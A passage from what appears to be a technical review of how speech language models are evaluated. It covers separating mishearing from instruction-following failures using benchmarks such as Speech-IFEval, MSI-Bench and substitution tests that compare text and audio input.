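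Parloa also found that about 20% of the items it retested changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, although the recordings and settings were the same. The overall scores stayed about the same because the changes cancelled out. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a single transcript to explain a particular failure, because the model may have heard the code correctly when it transcribed and incorrectly when it answered, or the reverse.

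### Predicting whether the model will hear correctly

A simpler idea is to ask the model whether it can hear the recording well enough. Javadi, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You*, tried this with Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct, a small speech model from 2024. They added noise to recordings, had the model transcribe them, and separately asked it to predict, yes or no, whether its transcript would be free of errors. Despite the paper's title, the model mostly answered yes, even for recordings that it transcribed badly. Giving it one example each of a reliable and an unreliable recording helped only a little.

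Newer models may do somewhat better, at least in their behavior. Ray and Barres found that GPT-realtime-2 checked 66% of its wrong first values with the customer and 50% of its correct ones, and Gemini's figures were similar. This suggests some sensitivity to error, but an evaluator could not use these checks to separate misheard requests from the rest. Grok checked nearly all values, whether or not they were correct.

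Javadi and colleagues got much better predictions from the audio encoder. They kept the encoder frozen and trained a small classifier on its output to predict how badly the model would transcribe the recording.

To train the classifier, they needed recordings with known levels of difficulty. They expressed the amount of noise as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

SNR = 20 log₁₀( size of the speech signal / size of the noise signal )

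At 0 dB the speech and the noise are equally strong, and at 20 dB the speech has ten times the amplitude of the noise. For each recording and each noise, Javadi and colleagues looked for the critical noise level, the lowest SNR at which the model's WER stays at or below a chosen limit (0%, 10% or 30%). A binary search can find this level. It starts at the middle of the range from −20 to 30 dB, has the model transcribe the recording mixed with noise at that SNR, and then repeats the test in the upper or lower half of the range. About seven attempts narrow the answer to half a decibel.

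The three critical levels divide the range into four classes. For an imaginary recording with critical levels of 12, 6 and −1 dB, they would be:

| Class | WER | SNR for this recording |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 0% | 12 dB or higher |
| Minor degradation | Above 0%, up to 10% | From 6 to just under 12 dB |
| Moderate degradation | Above 10%, up to 30% | From −1 to just under 6 dB |
| Severe degradation | Above 30% | Below −1 dB |

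The search has to start again for each recording because the critical levels vary widely, even with the same type of noise. At 8 dB, the model might transcribe one sentence perfectly and lose a third of another. Predictions from the SNR alone classified only 65% of the test recordings correctly.

The classifier got 83% right. Its macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives each of the four classes equal weight, was 81.10%. It scored 78.09% on voices, noises and rooms that differed from those in its training. The best competing methods reached 70.77% and 66.16%. Javadi and colleagues found the same pattern with two other speech models. For one of them, Phi-4-multimodal, however, a simple measure of the model's uncertainty while transcribing came within about five points of the classifier.

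An evaluator could use such a classifier to sort recordings before scoring the replies. Model A from the earlier example hears 85% of requests correctly, follows 90% of those and scores 78% overall. Suppose the classifier accepts 99.5% of the requests that the model hears correctly, the share of reliable recordings it recognized for Qwen2-Audio, and 20% of the misheard ones. The model would then score about 87% on the accepted requests, much closer to the 90% that the evaluator wants to measure. The method would also work on recordings from real users, which have no reference transcripts.

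The classifier learned mostly about noise, music and echo. Javadi and colleagues left out recordings that the model transcribed poorly even when they were clean, and their training speech came from audiobooks. An unfamiliar accent or a rare name can cause a mishearing even in a clean recording, and they did not test whether the classifier would detect it.

It also has the weaknesses of the transcripts and WERs used to produce its labels. The airline request with one wrong character has a WER of 4%, so it counts as minor degradation, while the hesitant caller's harmless transcript, at 16.7%, counts as moderate degradation. Speech that a model understands well would be labeled severely degraded if the model translated it instead of transcribing it.

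Finally, the classifier gives one prediction for a whole recording, so it doesn't identify which words the model might mistranscribe. It also predicts how the model will transcribe the recording, not how it will respond. If the classifier rates the fruit request as reliable and the reply still includes a banana, a failure to follow the instruction becomes the more likely explanation. But the backbone may still have missed "without" when it processed the request to answer it.

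## Can instruction following be tested so that hearing hardly matters?

Evaluators who can't tell what a speech model heard can test it on instructions it can follow even if it misheard the recording. *Speech-IFEval* does this by adding a requirement unrelated to the recording to each written instruction, as in "Transcribe the speech. Please format your entire response in capital letters only." Here the test checks only whether the response is in capitals, so a wrong transcription can pass.

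### How *Speech-IFEval* works

Lu and colleagues divided the test into three groups of tasks. The first consists of closed-ended questions from existing speech benchmarks. The model has to transcribe a recording, name the speaker's emotion or gender, or answer a question from the speech part of MMAU, a test of audio understanding. Lu and colleagues added one constraint to the end of each original instruction, such as using only capitals, beginning or ending with a set phrase, putting the reply in double quotation marks, or writing it as valid JSON, a data format that software can read.

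The second group is creative writing. The model might have to describe the recording using the word "spicy", retell its content as a story of at least 100 words, or use bullet points to list two likely reasons someone made the recording. In the third group, the model gets closed-ended questions again, but with an instruction to work through them step by step.

A program based on IFEval's rules checks replies in the first two groups. Reasoning can't be checked by rules, so GPT-4o judges whether replies in the third group show a coherent, logical progression. The third group's scores therefore depend a little more on hearing, since a model that caught only fragments of a question might reason about it incoherently. The overall score, the instruction-following rate, is the average of the three groups' scores, so the instruction to reason step by step accounts for a third of it.

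### Comparing a speech model with its own backbone

A speech model might score low only because its backbone is weak. Vicuna-7B, a text model from 2023, received no audio and still used the required capitals or lower case in only 22.4% of its replies. Lu and colleagues therefore built a reference system for each speech model that had a suitable backbone. The system is a matched pipeline with added labels for the speaker's gender and emotion. Specialized models transcribe the recording and produce the labels, and the backbone receives the transcript and labels as text, along with the same written instruction.

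The forgetting rate is the relative difference between the two scores:

forgetting rate = (speech model − reference) / reference

The name refers to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities when trained on something new. A negative rate means the speech model follows instructions worse than its backbone. For DeSTA2, whose backbone is Llama3-8B-Instruct, the rate is (89.23 − 92.53) / 92.53, or −3.57%. For SALMONN, based on Vicuna-13B, it is (36.89 − 74.07) / 74.07, or −50.2%.

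| | Closed-ended questions | Creative writing | Step by step | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct (reference) | 93.35% | 93.75% | 90.50% | 92.53% |
| DeSTA2 | 83.71% | 92.49% | 91.50% | 89.23% |
| Vicuna-13B (reference) | 72.45% | 78.25% | 71.50% | 74.07% |
| SALMONN | 37.41% | 61.25% | 12.00% | 36.89% |

Although DeSTA2's average loss was small, it produced valid JSON in only 64.4% of cases, compared with 90.8% for its reference. It nearly matched the reference on creative writing and step-by-step reasoning. Other models had different weaknesses. DiVA, for example, used the required case 96% of the time but produced the required bullet points only 33% of the time, compared with 95% for its reference.

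Because the forgetting rate is relative, it also depends on how good the backbone was. LTU-AS, built on Vicuna-7B, has a forgetting rate of −54.9%, worse than SALMONN's, although it lost fewer percentage points (35.5 compared with 37.2). The two Qwen-Audio models have no forgetting rate because their backbone had no instruction training before it learned to process speech.

### Turning down the speech training

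SALMONN's loss could mean that speech training erased much of Vicuna's ability to follow instructions, or that the ability was still there but something suppressed it. SALMONN's design makes it possible to check. Its developers used LoRA, a method that leaves the backbone's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights. The model then runs on the sum of the two:

weights in use = original weights + (α / 32) × trained change

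SALMONN normally runs with α = 32, which applies the trained change in full. Lu and colleagues lowered α at test time, without retraining. The task scores below are for the original instructions, without an added constraint.

| α | Instruction-following rate | WER | Emotion | Gender | MMAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 36.89% | 2.64% | 33.0% | 72.5% | 32.13% |
| 16 | 64.26% | 4.87% | 31.5% | 14.5% | 38.74% |
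| 4 | 68.06% | 11.07% | 25.0% | 1.5% | 34.83% |
| 1 | 65.86% | 13.42% | 19.5% | 0.0% | 30.33% |

At α = 4, the forgetting rate shrank from −50.2% to −8.12%, so most of the lost ability was still in the backbone. Most of the remaining gap was in step-by-step reasoning. The WER quadrupled and the emotion and gender scores fell, but the MMAU score was slightly higher than at full strength.

Poor hearing alone can't explain gender scores this low. A model that couldn't tell men's voices from women's would still get about half the answers right by guessing. A score of 0% suggests that SALMONN stopped giving usable answers. When Lu and colleagues added a format constraint to the same kind of question, its accuracy at α = 1 rose to 33%.

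In *DeSTA2.5-Audio*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained several speech models on the same recordings and prompts but changed which text model wrote the example answers. With Llama-3.1-8B as the backbone and LoRA weights added, the forgetting rate was −2.52% when the backbone itself wrote the answers and −10.11% when Qwen2.5 wrote them. The researchers suggest that the LoRA weights absorb the other model's way of answering. That would explain why reducing the influence of these weights helped SALMONN.

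The version trained on Qwen2.5's answers nevertheless scored higher on Dynamic-SUPERB, a set of 48 speech-classification tasks (69.43% against 66.52%). A developer who looked only at that benchmark would have picked the model that is worse at following instructions.

Lu, Chen and colleagues trained only the connector of their full model, DeSTA2.5-Audio, using the backbone's own answers, and kept the encoder and backbone frozen. The model scored 93.89% on *Speech-IFEval*, compared with 93.52% for its reference, so it shows no measurable forgetting. However, it is helped by a Whisper transcript, which it gives the backbone whenever it detects speech. In *Alignment Is All You Need*, Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026) also trained only the connector, and they reported the best result among openly available models on the instruction-following part of another test, MMAU-Pro. Adding audio therefore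 does not inevitably make a model lose its ability to follow instructions.

### Instruction trouble that looks like bad hearing

*Speech-IFEval* also provides evidence of the opposite mistake, in which trouble following instructions looks like a speech-recognition error. Lu and colleagues tested transcription with the original instruction and again with a format constraint added.

| | WER, original instruction | WER, constraint added |
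|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 2.64% | 18.48% |
| Qwen-Audio-Chat | 2.49% | 26.25% |
| LTU-AS | 17.31% | 178.69% |
| BLSP-emo | 56.14% | 25.93% |
| Llama3-8B reading Whisper's transcript | 7.98% | 5.18% |

The encoders in these models don't receive the written instruction, so an instruction to use capitals or quotation marks can't make a recording harder to hear. The change in WER must have arisen later, when the backbone combined the audio with the prompt. Greetings and introductory phrases probably don't explain it, because Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o extract the transcription from each reply before they calculated the WER. They found that most models changed their answers when a constraint was present and that some, including LTU-AS, invented content. At least 78 points of LTU-AS's 178.69% WER must come from added words.

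An evaluator who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that SALMONN is a poor recogniser. But with the constraint, BLSP-emo's WER fell by more than half, perhaps because the longer instruction made it clearer that the model should transcribe the speech rather than respond to it.

The last row of the table is the clearest case, because Llama3-8B received only text. Whisper's transcripts had a WER of 2.49%. When Llama3-8B had to output the transcription from them, the WER rose to 7.98%, so the model added more errors than Whisper had made. *SpeechMapper* (2026) describes the same problem with perfect transcripts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to repeat the reference transcripts of a set of audiobook recordings. Even with the best prompt, nine outputs had a WER above 200%, because the model corrected or continued the text, for instance by completing a Bible passage.

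A scoring rule can also mix recognition errors with instruction-following failures. *ISA-Bench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests how nine speech models respond to changes in an instruction's wording, required format and number of tasks. It scores a reply in the wrong format as if it were empty. In transcription, an empty reply has a WER of 100%, because every word is missing. Suppose a model transcribes every recording with a WER of 3% but omits the required opening phrase from a fifth of its replies. Its score would be 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 100%, or 22.4%.

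*ISA-Bench* can also make the reverse mistake of counting recognition errors as instruction-following failures. To catch models that chat instead of transcribing, Li and colleagues treat a WER of 100% and three or more added words as signs that a reply did not follow the instruction. *A Survey on Speech Large Language Models for Understanding* (2024) also examined added words to measure instruction following. Counting added words is reasonable for clean audiobook recordings, on which a good model rarely adds three words by accident. On noisy recordings, a model that tried to transcribe could mishear badly enough to be marked as not following the instruction.

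Li and colleagues report the share of replies in the right format separately, which is more useful here. By that measure, models again often had difficulty with JSON. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) notes that compliance with such formats often fell below 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled most of the other variations but failed on JSON. Li and colleagues say that repairing its JSON-style replies would raise its overall score, so some of its failures were probably small syntax errors.

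### Does the recording still matter?

In *Speech-IFEval*, a model doesn't need to hear the recording correctly, but the recording is still part of its input and might interfere with its answers. Li, Lin and Lee (2025) tested this in *When Silence Matters*, using written questions that needed no audio. Adding five seconds of silence barely changed the average scores. On a set of school mathematics problems, Phi-4-multimodal's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.2%, and Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's stayed at 79.2%. But about 13% of Phi-4's answers and 10% of Qwen's switched between right and wrong. Longer silences and louder noise had larger effects.

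This makes the forgetting rate harder to interpret, because the speech model receives audio and its reference system receives only text. The difference between their scores could reflect what the speech model lost in training, the effect of having audio in the input, or both. For SALMONN, the LoRA result suggests training was the main cause. At α = 4, the model still received the audio and could transcribe it with a WER of 11%, yet it scored within about six points of its reference.

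A recording's content can also be a distraction. *Hello-Chat* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) paired the written instruction "no matter the message in the audio, simply answer 'yes'!" with recordings from several benchmarks, so a model that could hear nothing could score 100%.

| | Correct "yes" replies | Transcription error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 100% | 3.51% |
| Gemini3-Preview | 88% | 4.06% |
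| GPT-4o-Audio | 23% | 6.45% |
| Kimi-Audio | 22% | 3.36% |
| MiDashengLM | 0% | 4.50% |

Kimi-Audio transcribed slightly more accurately than Qwen3-Omni but followed the instruction less than a quarter as often. Good hearing may make this task harder, since some recordings contained spoken questions, and a model that understands a question may answer it instead of following the instruction. The test has only one instruction and comes from a company comparing its own model, Hello-Chat, with competitors, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the differences. Qwen3-Omni and Hello-Chat both scored 100%, so the test can't distinguish among the best models.

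### Newer models and broader tests

The speech models in *Speech-IFEval* date from 2023 and 2024, and several newer ones do much better. *When Demonstrations Fail* (Piao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reused the closed-ended and step-by-step parts of the test, with 988 items. Qwen2-Audio, one of the older models, followed the constraint 40% of the time. Phi-4-multimodal reached 60%, Qwen2.5-Omni 83% and DeSTA2.5-Audio 95%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 92% without its reasoning mode and 99% with it. Basic format rules are too easy to reveal much about models at that level.

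Piao and colleagues then gave the models worked examples, each with a recording, an instruction and a correctly formatted answer. A single example raised Phi-4's score from 60% to 98.6%, so the model could already produce the formats. It may not have learned to follow the written rule, though. When Piao and colleagues removed the rule and left only the example, Phi-4 still used the right format 85% of the time, probably by copying. DeSTA2.5-Audio, which followed written rules far better, used the right format only 34% of the time under the same conditions. The examples did little to improve either model's accuracy on the speech tasks themselves.

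A test that checks only the format can't show whether a reply is also correct. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IFEval-Audio*, therefore scored the two separately. Their 280 items pair a recording with a written instruction about content, capitals, symbols, lists, length or an output format such as JSON. One score covers compliance with the instruction, and a judge compares the meaning of the reply with a reference answer. They also report how often a reply passes both checks, which makes it possible to work out all four combinations. For the 50 items about output formats, the numbers are:

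| | GPT-4o-Audio | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Right content, right format | 33 | 4 |
| Right content, wrong format | 2 | 19 |
| Wrong content, right format | 13 | 7 |
| Wrong content, wrong format | 2 | 20 |

Most of GPT-4o-Audio's failures had the right format but the wrong content. Qwen2-Audio often got the content right but the format wrong, partly because it left out the double quotation marks that JSON requires. The 19 replies with the right content and the wrong format are good evidence of an instruction-following failure, because the model evidently understood the recording. The 13 with the wrong content are harder to interpret, because GPT-4o-Audio may have misheard or reasoned badly, or the judge may have marked it unfairly.

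All of these tests cover a narrow range of instructions. *Speech-IFEval* has seven types of constraint that a program checks, plus the instruction to reason step by step. Tests for text models cover a much wider range. According to *ComplexIF* (2026), IFBench added 58 types to IFEval's 25, and AdvancedIF uses yes-or-no criteria, written by people and checked by a judge, for instructions that depend on meaning. A test of capitals and quotation marks doesn't cover requests such as "Explain this to my grandmother without sounding patronizing."

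Format rules can be easy to satisfy without doing the task. In an extreme example from *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026), a one-letter response would pass an IFEval prompt that asks for a story in which the letter "i" appears no more than twice.

### From written to spoken instructions

If the results carried over to spoken requests, they would solve much of the problem. A written test offers an estimate of f, the chance of following a request once heard, in the earlier formula for the score. With an estimate of g, the chance of passing after a mishearing, the evaluator can then calculate h, the chance of hearing correctly:

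h = (success − g) / (f − g)

Model A scored 78% on spoken requests, with g at 10%. If a written test put f at 90%, h would be 0.68 / 0.80, or 85%, the correct value. But the calculation is sensitive to errors in f. If the written test put f at 85%, five points too low, h would come out at about 91%, and the evaluator would attribute too few of the failures to mishearing.

The estimate of f could easily be off by that much, because a model may follow typed instructions more reliably than spoken ones even when it recognizes every word. The two kinds of test also tend to use different prompts. DeSTA2.5-Audio scored 93.89% on *Speech-IFEval* but 66.42% on the spoken IFEval prompts in *VoiceBench*. A pipeline with the same backbone fell almost as far, from 93.52% to 69.53%. Harder prompts could explain both drops, and so could recognition errors, since both systems receive Whisper's transcripts.

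*ESCUCHA* (2026) gives the constraint in speech in 100 of its Spanish test items. Spoken constraints make a test more realistic, but they once again make the score depend on hearing. To find out how much of a drop in score comes from the speech, an evaluator has to give the model the same request in both speech and text.

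## What changes when the audio is replaced by text?

In a substitution test, an evaluator gives one model the same task twice, first as a recording and then as a reference transcript. The text-audio gap is the difference between the two scores. A failure that disappears with the transcript came from how the model processed the audio, while one that remains would have occurred even if the model had recognized every word correctly.

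Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B in this way on 1,000 reasoning questions from *VoiceBench*.

| | Right from audio | Wrong from audio |
|---|---|---|
| **Right from text** | 541 | 178 |
| **Wrong from text** | 56 | 225 |

Replacing the audio with text raised the model's score from 59.7% to 71.9%. The change corrected 178 answers but made 56 others wrong, so the net gain of 12.2 points understates how many questions the model got wrong only from audio. The other 225 of the 403 wrong answers from audio were also wrong from text, so better speech recognition alone would probably not have fixed them. Each question has only two possible answers, so lucky guesses account for some of the changes in both directions.

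### What the gap includes

The 178 questions that the model got right only from text are not necessarily ones it misheard. It may have heard some of them correctly and still answered less well than it did in writing. The earlier formula for the score can include this possibility if f, the chance of following a request, has one value for written requests and another for spoken requests that the model heard correctly:

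gap = (1 − h)(f_text − g) + h(f_text − f_speech)

Here h is the chance of hearing the request correctly, and g is the chance of passing after a mishearing. A substitution test measures only the sum of the two terms, where the first is the loss from mishearing and the second is the loss on requests that the model heard correctly.

In the earlier example, Model A correctly recognizes 85% of spoken requests and follows 90% of those, while Model B correctly recognizes 98% and follows 79% of those. Suppose both models score 90% on written requests.

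| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on written requests | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Score on spoken requests | 78.0% | 77.6% |
| Text-audio gap | 12.0 points | 12.4 points |
| Part due to mishearing | 12.0 points | 1.6 points |
| Part lost after correct hearing | 0 points | 10.8 points |

Models A and B have almost the same gap between their text and audio scores, but better speech recognition would help only Model A. Spoken wording, hesitations and shorter reasoning could all contribute to Model B's lower score on audio.

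The test also requires using the same model for audio and text. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) instead compares voice models with the best text models, from the same family where possible, because voice models are built to respond quickly even when they receive text. This comparison helps someone choose between a voice product and a text product, but the gap it measures also includes the effects of all other differences between the models.

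Transcripts can also leave out information that the task needs. In *AUDITA* (2026), which tests models with questions about audio, GPT-4o answered 14.87% of the questions correctly from the recordings and 7.26% from Whisper transcripts, which don't convey melody or instruments. The substitution test is therefore most informative when the words alone determine the right answer.

The gap in scores between text and audio input depends heavily on the task. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) reports an average gap of 3.1 points for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on a set of common benchmarks and 19.7 points on tasks that need more reasoning.

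### Conversations with several speakers

*MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to conversations in which two or three people share a voice assistant. The benchmark has 1,152 short scenes, half in English and half in Mandarin. A language model wrote the scenes, synthetic voices perform them over background noise, and people checked each one. Every scene ends with a request to the assistant. To pass, a reply must meet all the criteria for that scene, including any tool call. The best results were 66.8% in English, by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 54.5% in Mandarin, by GPT Realtime 2.1.

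A judge scored the criteria. It agreed with human raters on 82.6% of decisions, slightly more often than the raters agreed with one another.

For the substitution test, Xiong and colleagues used two types of English scene, 96 of each. In one type, a person asks for something that only another speaker can authorize. In the other, someone tells the assistant to keep a fact from a particular person, who then asks about it. For example, a mother forbids the assistant to tell Dad what his birthday present is or what it cost. When Dad asked, Gemma 4-12B, a small open model from Google, told him it was an espresso machine and gave the price. The model may have missed the instruction, failed to recognize who was asking, or understood both and answered anyway.

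Xiong and colleagues reran nine model configurations on transcripts that named the speaker of each line. With its reasoning mode off, Gemma 4-12B's pass rate rose from 42.7% to 84.4% on the authorization scenes and from 38.5% to 85.4% on the secrecy scenes. Using transcripts eliminated about three quarters of its failures and brought it about level with the two Gemini configurations, which gained at most 10.4 points and still failed 10–22% of the scenes. The size of Gemini's gain is uncertain because 10.4 points is only ten of 96 scenes, but its remaining failures can't be due to mishearing.

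The other open models varied more. Averaged over the two types of scene, the Gemma and MiMo-Audio-7B configurations gained 21–44 points, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gained 8.3 and Phi-4-multimodal gained 2.1. Phi-4's average gain was small because it improved on authorization but got worse on secrecy.

The models had to reply in a fixed data format, so Xiong and colleagues counted invalid replies to check whether better formatting explained any of the gains from text. Fewer than 3.2% of replies were invalid with either audio or text, except for MiMo-Audio's replies to audio. Gemma made no format errors with either input, so formatting can't explain its gain of 42–47 points.

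Xiong and colleagues conclude that Gemma's gain is perceptual. This is plausible, but the format check rules out only one alternative. Gemma may also reason less well about correctly recognized speech than about text, which would produce the same kind of gain.

The transcripts also included speaker labels, which matter because both types of scene depend on who said what. With the labels, a model that had recognized every word but confused the mother's voice with the father's would improve just as much as one that had missed the mother's instruction. A transcript without names would help separate these explanations. Gemma's gain also can't serve as an estimate for ordinary requests, where only one person speaks.

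Across four of the stronger models, scenes with three speakers were no harder than scenes with two, which is slight evidence against voice confusion as the main problem.

Some failures persisted when transcripts replaced the audio. In one scene, a teenager wants a more expensive phone plan, and his mother, who holds the account, says, "We'll deal with it another day." He then asks the assistant to make the change immediately. The assistant should wait, because she has neither agreed nor refused. In scenes like this, the open models treated the lack of a decision as consent and carried out the request 28.6% of the time with audio and 33.3% of the time with transcripts. They made the mistake at least as often when they had the exact words and the speakers' names, so clearer speech wouldn't have helped.

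Models also often spoke when nobody had addressed them. Xiong and colleagues stopped some recordings while the people were still talking to one another, so the correct response was silence. Gemini 3.1 Pro responded anyway in 21.5% of the English cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 48.2%, although their overall pass rates were only 3.6 points apart. The open models responded in at least 66.1% of these cases, except for Qwen2-Audio, which rarely answered at all.

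In another test, a bystander made an unrelated remark while the model was answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro still gave a correct answer in 86.5% of cases, compared with 43.6% for Qwen3-Omni-30B. These two tests used audio, so they don't show whether the models failed to identify who was being addressed or identified this correctly and responded anyway.

### Do models admit that they didn't hear?

A model's statement that it missed a detail is direct evidence of a hearing problem. Xiong and colleagues tested how often models make such statements, using scenes in which the necessary fact occurs only in background speech. At a cookout, for instance, a neighbor mentions that outdoor music must now stop at nine. The host then asks the assistant to switch off the speaker at "whatever time they just said over the fence." If the assistant missed the time, it should say so and ask what the time was.

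They mixed the 96 English scenes of this type at seven loudness levels, using the same voice recordings each time. At +8 dB, the background speech had about two and a half times the amplitude of the foreground speech, and at −8 dB the ratio was reversed. Three people did the same task for comparison.

| | +8 dB | −8 dB |
|---|---|---|
| People who caught the detail | 98.5% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro caught the detail | 62.5% | 15.6% |
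| Gemini 3.1 Pro admitted a miss | 44.4% of misses | 6.2% of misses |
| GPT Audio 1.5 admitted a miss | 23.3% of misses | 10.5% of misses |

At the loudest level, people caught nearly everything and Gemini missed more than a third, so the recordings contained information that Gemini failed to use. At the quietest level, people did no better than Gemini. Failures there show how the model handles speech it can't make out, but little about how its hearing compares with a person's.

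Gemini reported a smaller share of its misses when the speech was quieter. At +8 dB, it missed the detail in 36 scenes and reported missing it in 16, which left 20 unsupported answers. At −8 dB, it missed the detail in 81 scenes and reported missing it in only 5, which left 76. GPT Realtime 2.1, on its medium reasoning setting, reported 42–56% of its misses at every level, so this decline is not inevitable. GPT Audio's decline was small enough to be due to chance.

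As the background speech became quieter, the three models also substituted a louder fact from the foreground more often, with the share of such answers rising from 6.9% to 18.4%.

### Replacing only the instruction

An evaluator can also replace only the spoken instruction with text and leave the task material unchanged. This reverses the design of *Speech-IFEval*, where the instruction is always written.

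Züfle and colleagues built their dataset, DoWhatISay, for this purpose. It covers nine tasks in 11 languages, with ten versions of the instruction for each task in each language. Nineteen speakers recorded the instructions on phones or laptops. The instructions are separate from the material, so an evaluator can pair the recordings with any existing benchmark.

The results are clearest for tasks where the material is text. In text translation, the passage to translate is always written, so speech-recognition errors can occur only in the instruction.

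| Task and measure | Model | Written instruction | Spoken instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text translation, quality score | Qwen2.5-Omni | 81.41 | 70.97 |
| Text translation, quality score | Phi-4-multimodal | 77.23 | 46.99 |
| Text summary, similarity to reference | Qwen2.5-Omni | 44.44 | 43.41 |
| Text summary, similarity to reference | Phi-4-multimodal | 45.81 | 40.91 |

Both models became worse at translating a text they could read perfectly, so the loss must come from the spoken instruction, which they either misheard or followed less well.

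Züfle and colleagues favor the second explanation. They transcribed the spoken instructions with Whisper, got a WER of 12.72%, and concluded that the recordings were clear enough. The argument is weak because that is still about one wrong word in eight. The WER was 26% for Dutch, one of the languages in which Qwen's performance fell the most. Whisper's transcripts also don't show which words Qwen recognized. A useful check would be to give Qwen those transcripts as written instructions. If it performed as well with them as with the original text, Whisper's errors would be harmless, although Qwen could still have made worse ones.

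When Qwen had to produce speech, it scored almost the same with spoken instructions as with written ones. In speech-to-speech translation, for example, it scored 72.10 with written instructions and 72.08 with spoken ones. Züfle and colleagues interpret this as an effect of the type of output. But the instructions for these tasks were all in English, because Qwen could produce speech only in English and the instructions were always in the output language. Qwen's score also dropped only slightly on English question answering, where it replied in text (from 27.85 to 27.12). Better recognition of English might explain the result instead.

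*InSerter* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SpeechInstructBench, which comes closer to the spoken requests that people make to assistants. The benchmark's basic English test has 432 IFEval prompts that suit speech, read by synthetic voices. A speech model based on Qwen2-Audio met 31.7% of the constraints when given the requests as audio, 23.3 points fewer than when given them as text.

Wang and colleagues reduced that gap to 1.3 points by training the model on text mixed with synthetic speech. They converted random stretches of ordinary text into about 300,000 hours of speech and trained the model to predict the written words that followed each stretch. The comparison model had the same amount of training data but no such mixtures. With the new training and some further training on continuing spoken text, the score on spoken requests rose to 51.4%.

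The gaps imply that the score on written requests fell slightly, from about 55.0% to 52.7%, so nearly all of the narrowing came from the improvement on speech. The model still failed almost half of the constraints in both forms. A small text-audio gap shows only that the model does about as well on speech as on text, and a model that failed every constraint in both forms would have no gap.

The improvement didn't fully carry over to other tests. On a set of multiple-choice science questions in *VoiceBench*, the same model scored 83.52% from text and 77.14% from speech. The result also doesn't show whether the training made the model better at recognizing words or at using words it could already recognize.

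The gap between text and audio scores can also narrow while the text score improves. In *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Omni's average text score on two question-answering tests from 76.17% to 78.56%, and its audio score reached 76.84%.

### Letting the model read its own transcript

To divide the gap into its two parts, an evaluator needs a third score. Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, obtained one for images while developing a training method called TIGER. They turned 500 written mathematics problems into pictures of text and tested each model in three ways. It solved the original text, solved the picture, and solved text that it had itself extracted from the picture in a separate step. The total loss then has two parts:

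text − image = (text − own extraction) + (own extraction − image)

The first part is the loss from reading errors, because the model works with text both times but relies on its own reading the second time. The second part is whatever the model loses by answering directly from the picture.

| Model | Original text | Own extraction | Picture | Lost in reading | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
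| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.07% | 44.73% | 37.27% | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.87% | 52.93% | 39.93% | −2.1 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.80% | 64.80% | 58.27% | −1.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.53% | 76.40% | 70.87% | −0.9 | 5.5 |

The models did about as well with text they had extracted from the picture as with the original text, so they could evidently read the problems. Nearly all of the loss arose when they answered directly from the picture. That loss might still include some reading errors, since a model may read less carefully when it isn't asked to write the text out.

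Lau and colleagues also report that 92.36% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers came after it had extracted the problem correctly. This figure is less informative than it looks because the model extracted 484 of the 500 problems correctly, so most of its errors would fall in that group even if reading mattered a great deal. It got 27% of the correctly extracted problems wrong and 69% of the other 16. It also failed about 24% of the problems when given the original text, so many of the errors in the 92.36% have nothing to do with images. Comparing the three scores gives better evidence because it accounts for those failures.

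The extraction step can introduce errors. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used the same method on school mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 scored 95.83% from text and 96.51% from pictures, but only 68.16% from its own extractions. The extractions probably left out or changed something that the model could use when given the picture. The formula instead treats the gap as a loss of about 28 points in reading, which the model then regained by answering from the picture.

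Hsu and colleagues used a similar design with speech. They gave Qwen2.5-Omni the same 1,000 reasoning questions in three forms, under slightly different settings from those of the first comparison. The model scored 74.1% from correct text, 71.5% from Whisper transcripts and 61.5% from audio. Replacing the audio with transcripts therefore closed 10.0 points of the 12.6-point gap between audio and correct text, and the remaining 2.6 points could be due to chance.

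However, the transcripts came from Whisper, so the 2.6 points measure the effect of Whisper's errors. If Qwen recognizes speech less accurately than Whisper, its recognition errors also account for some of the other 10.0 points. Hsu and colleagues also found a case where Qwen did worse with transcripts than with audio. On a spoken version of the knowledge test MMLU, it scored 73.49% from correct text, 70.24% from audio and 59.23% from transcripts, even though Whisper's average WER on a sample was only 3.28%.

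Other evidence suggests that much of the 10.0-point gap was not due to misheard words. In *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), most of the gap came from one of the four tasks. In that task, one person tells the truth or lies, a second makes a claim about the first, and so on along a chain. Qwen got 86.8% right from text and 52.8% from speech, which is about what guessing would give. On the other three tasks together, it did slightly better from speech.

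The chains are full of names, which recognisers often get wrong. To test whether that mattered, Hsu and colleagues replaced every name in the written version with a random string. Qwen's accuracy fell by 3.6 points, far less than the 34-point gap. The test may underestimate the harm from mishearing if each person kept the same random string throughout, because a listener who hears "Ka" as "Cass" in one sentence and "Kai" in the next loses the link between the two sentences.

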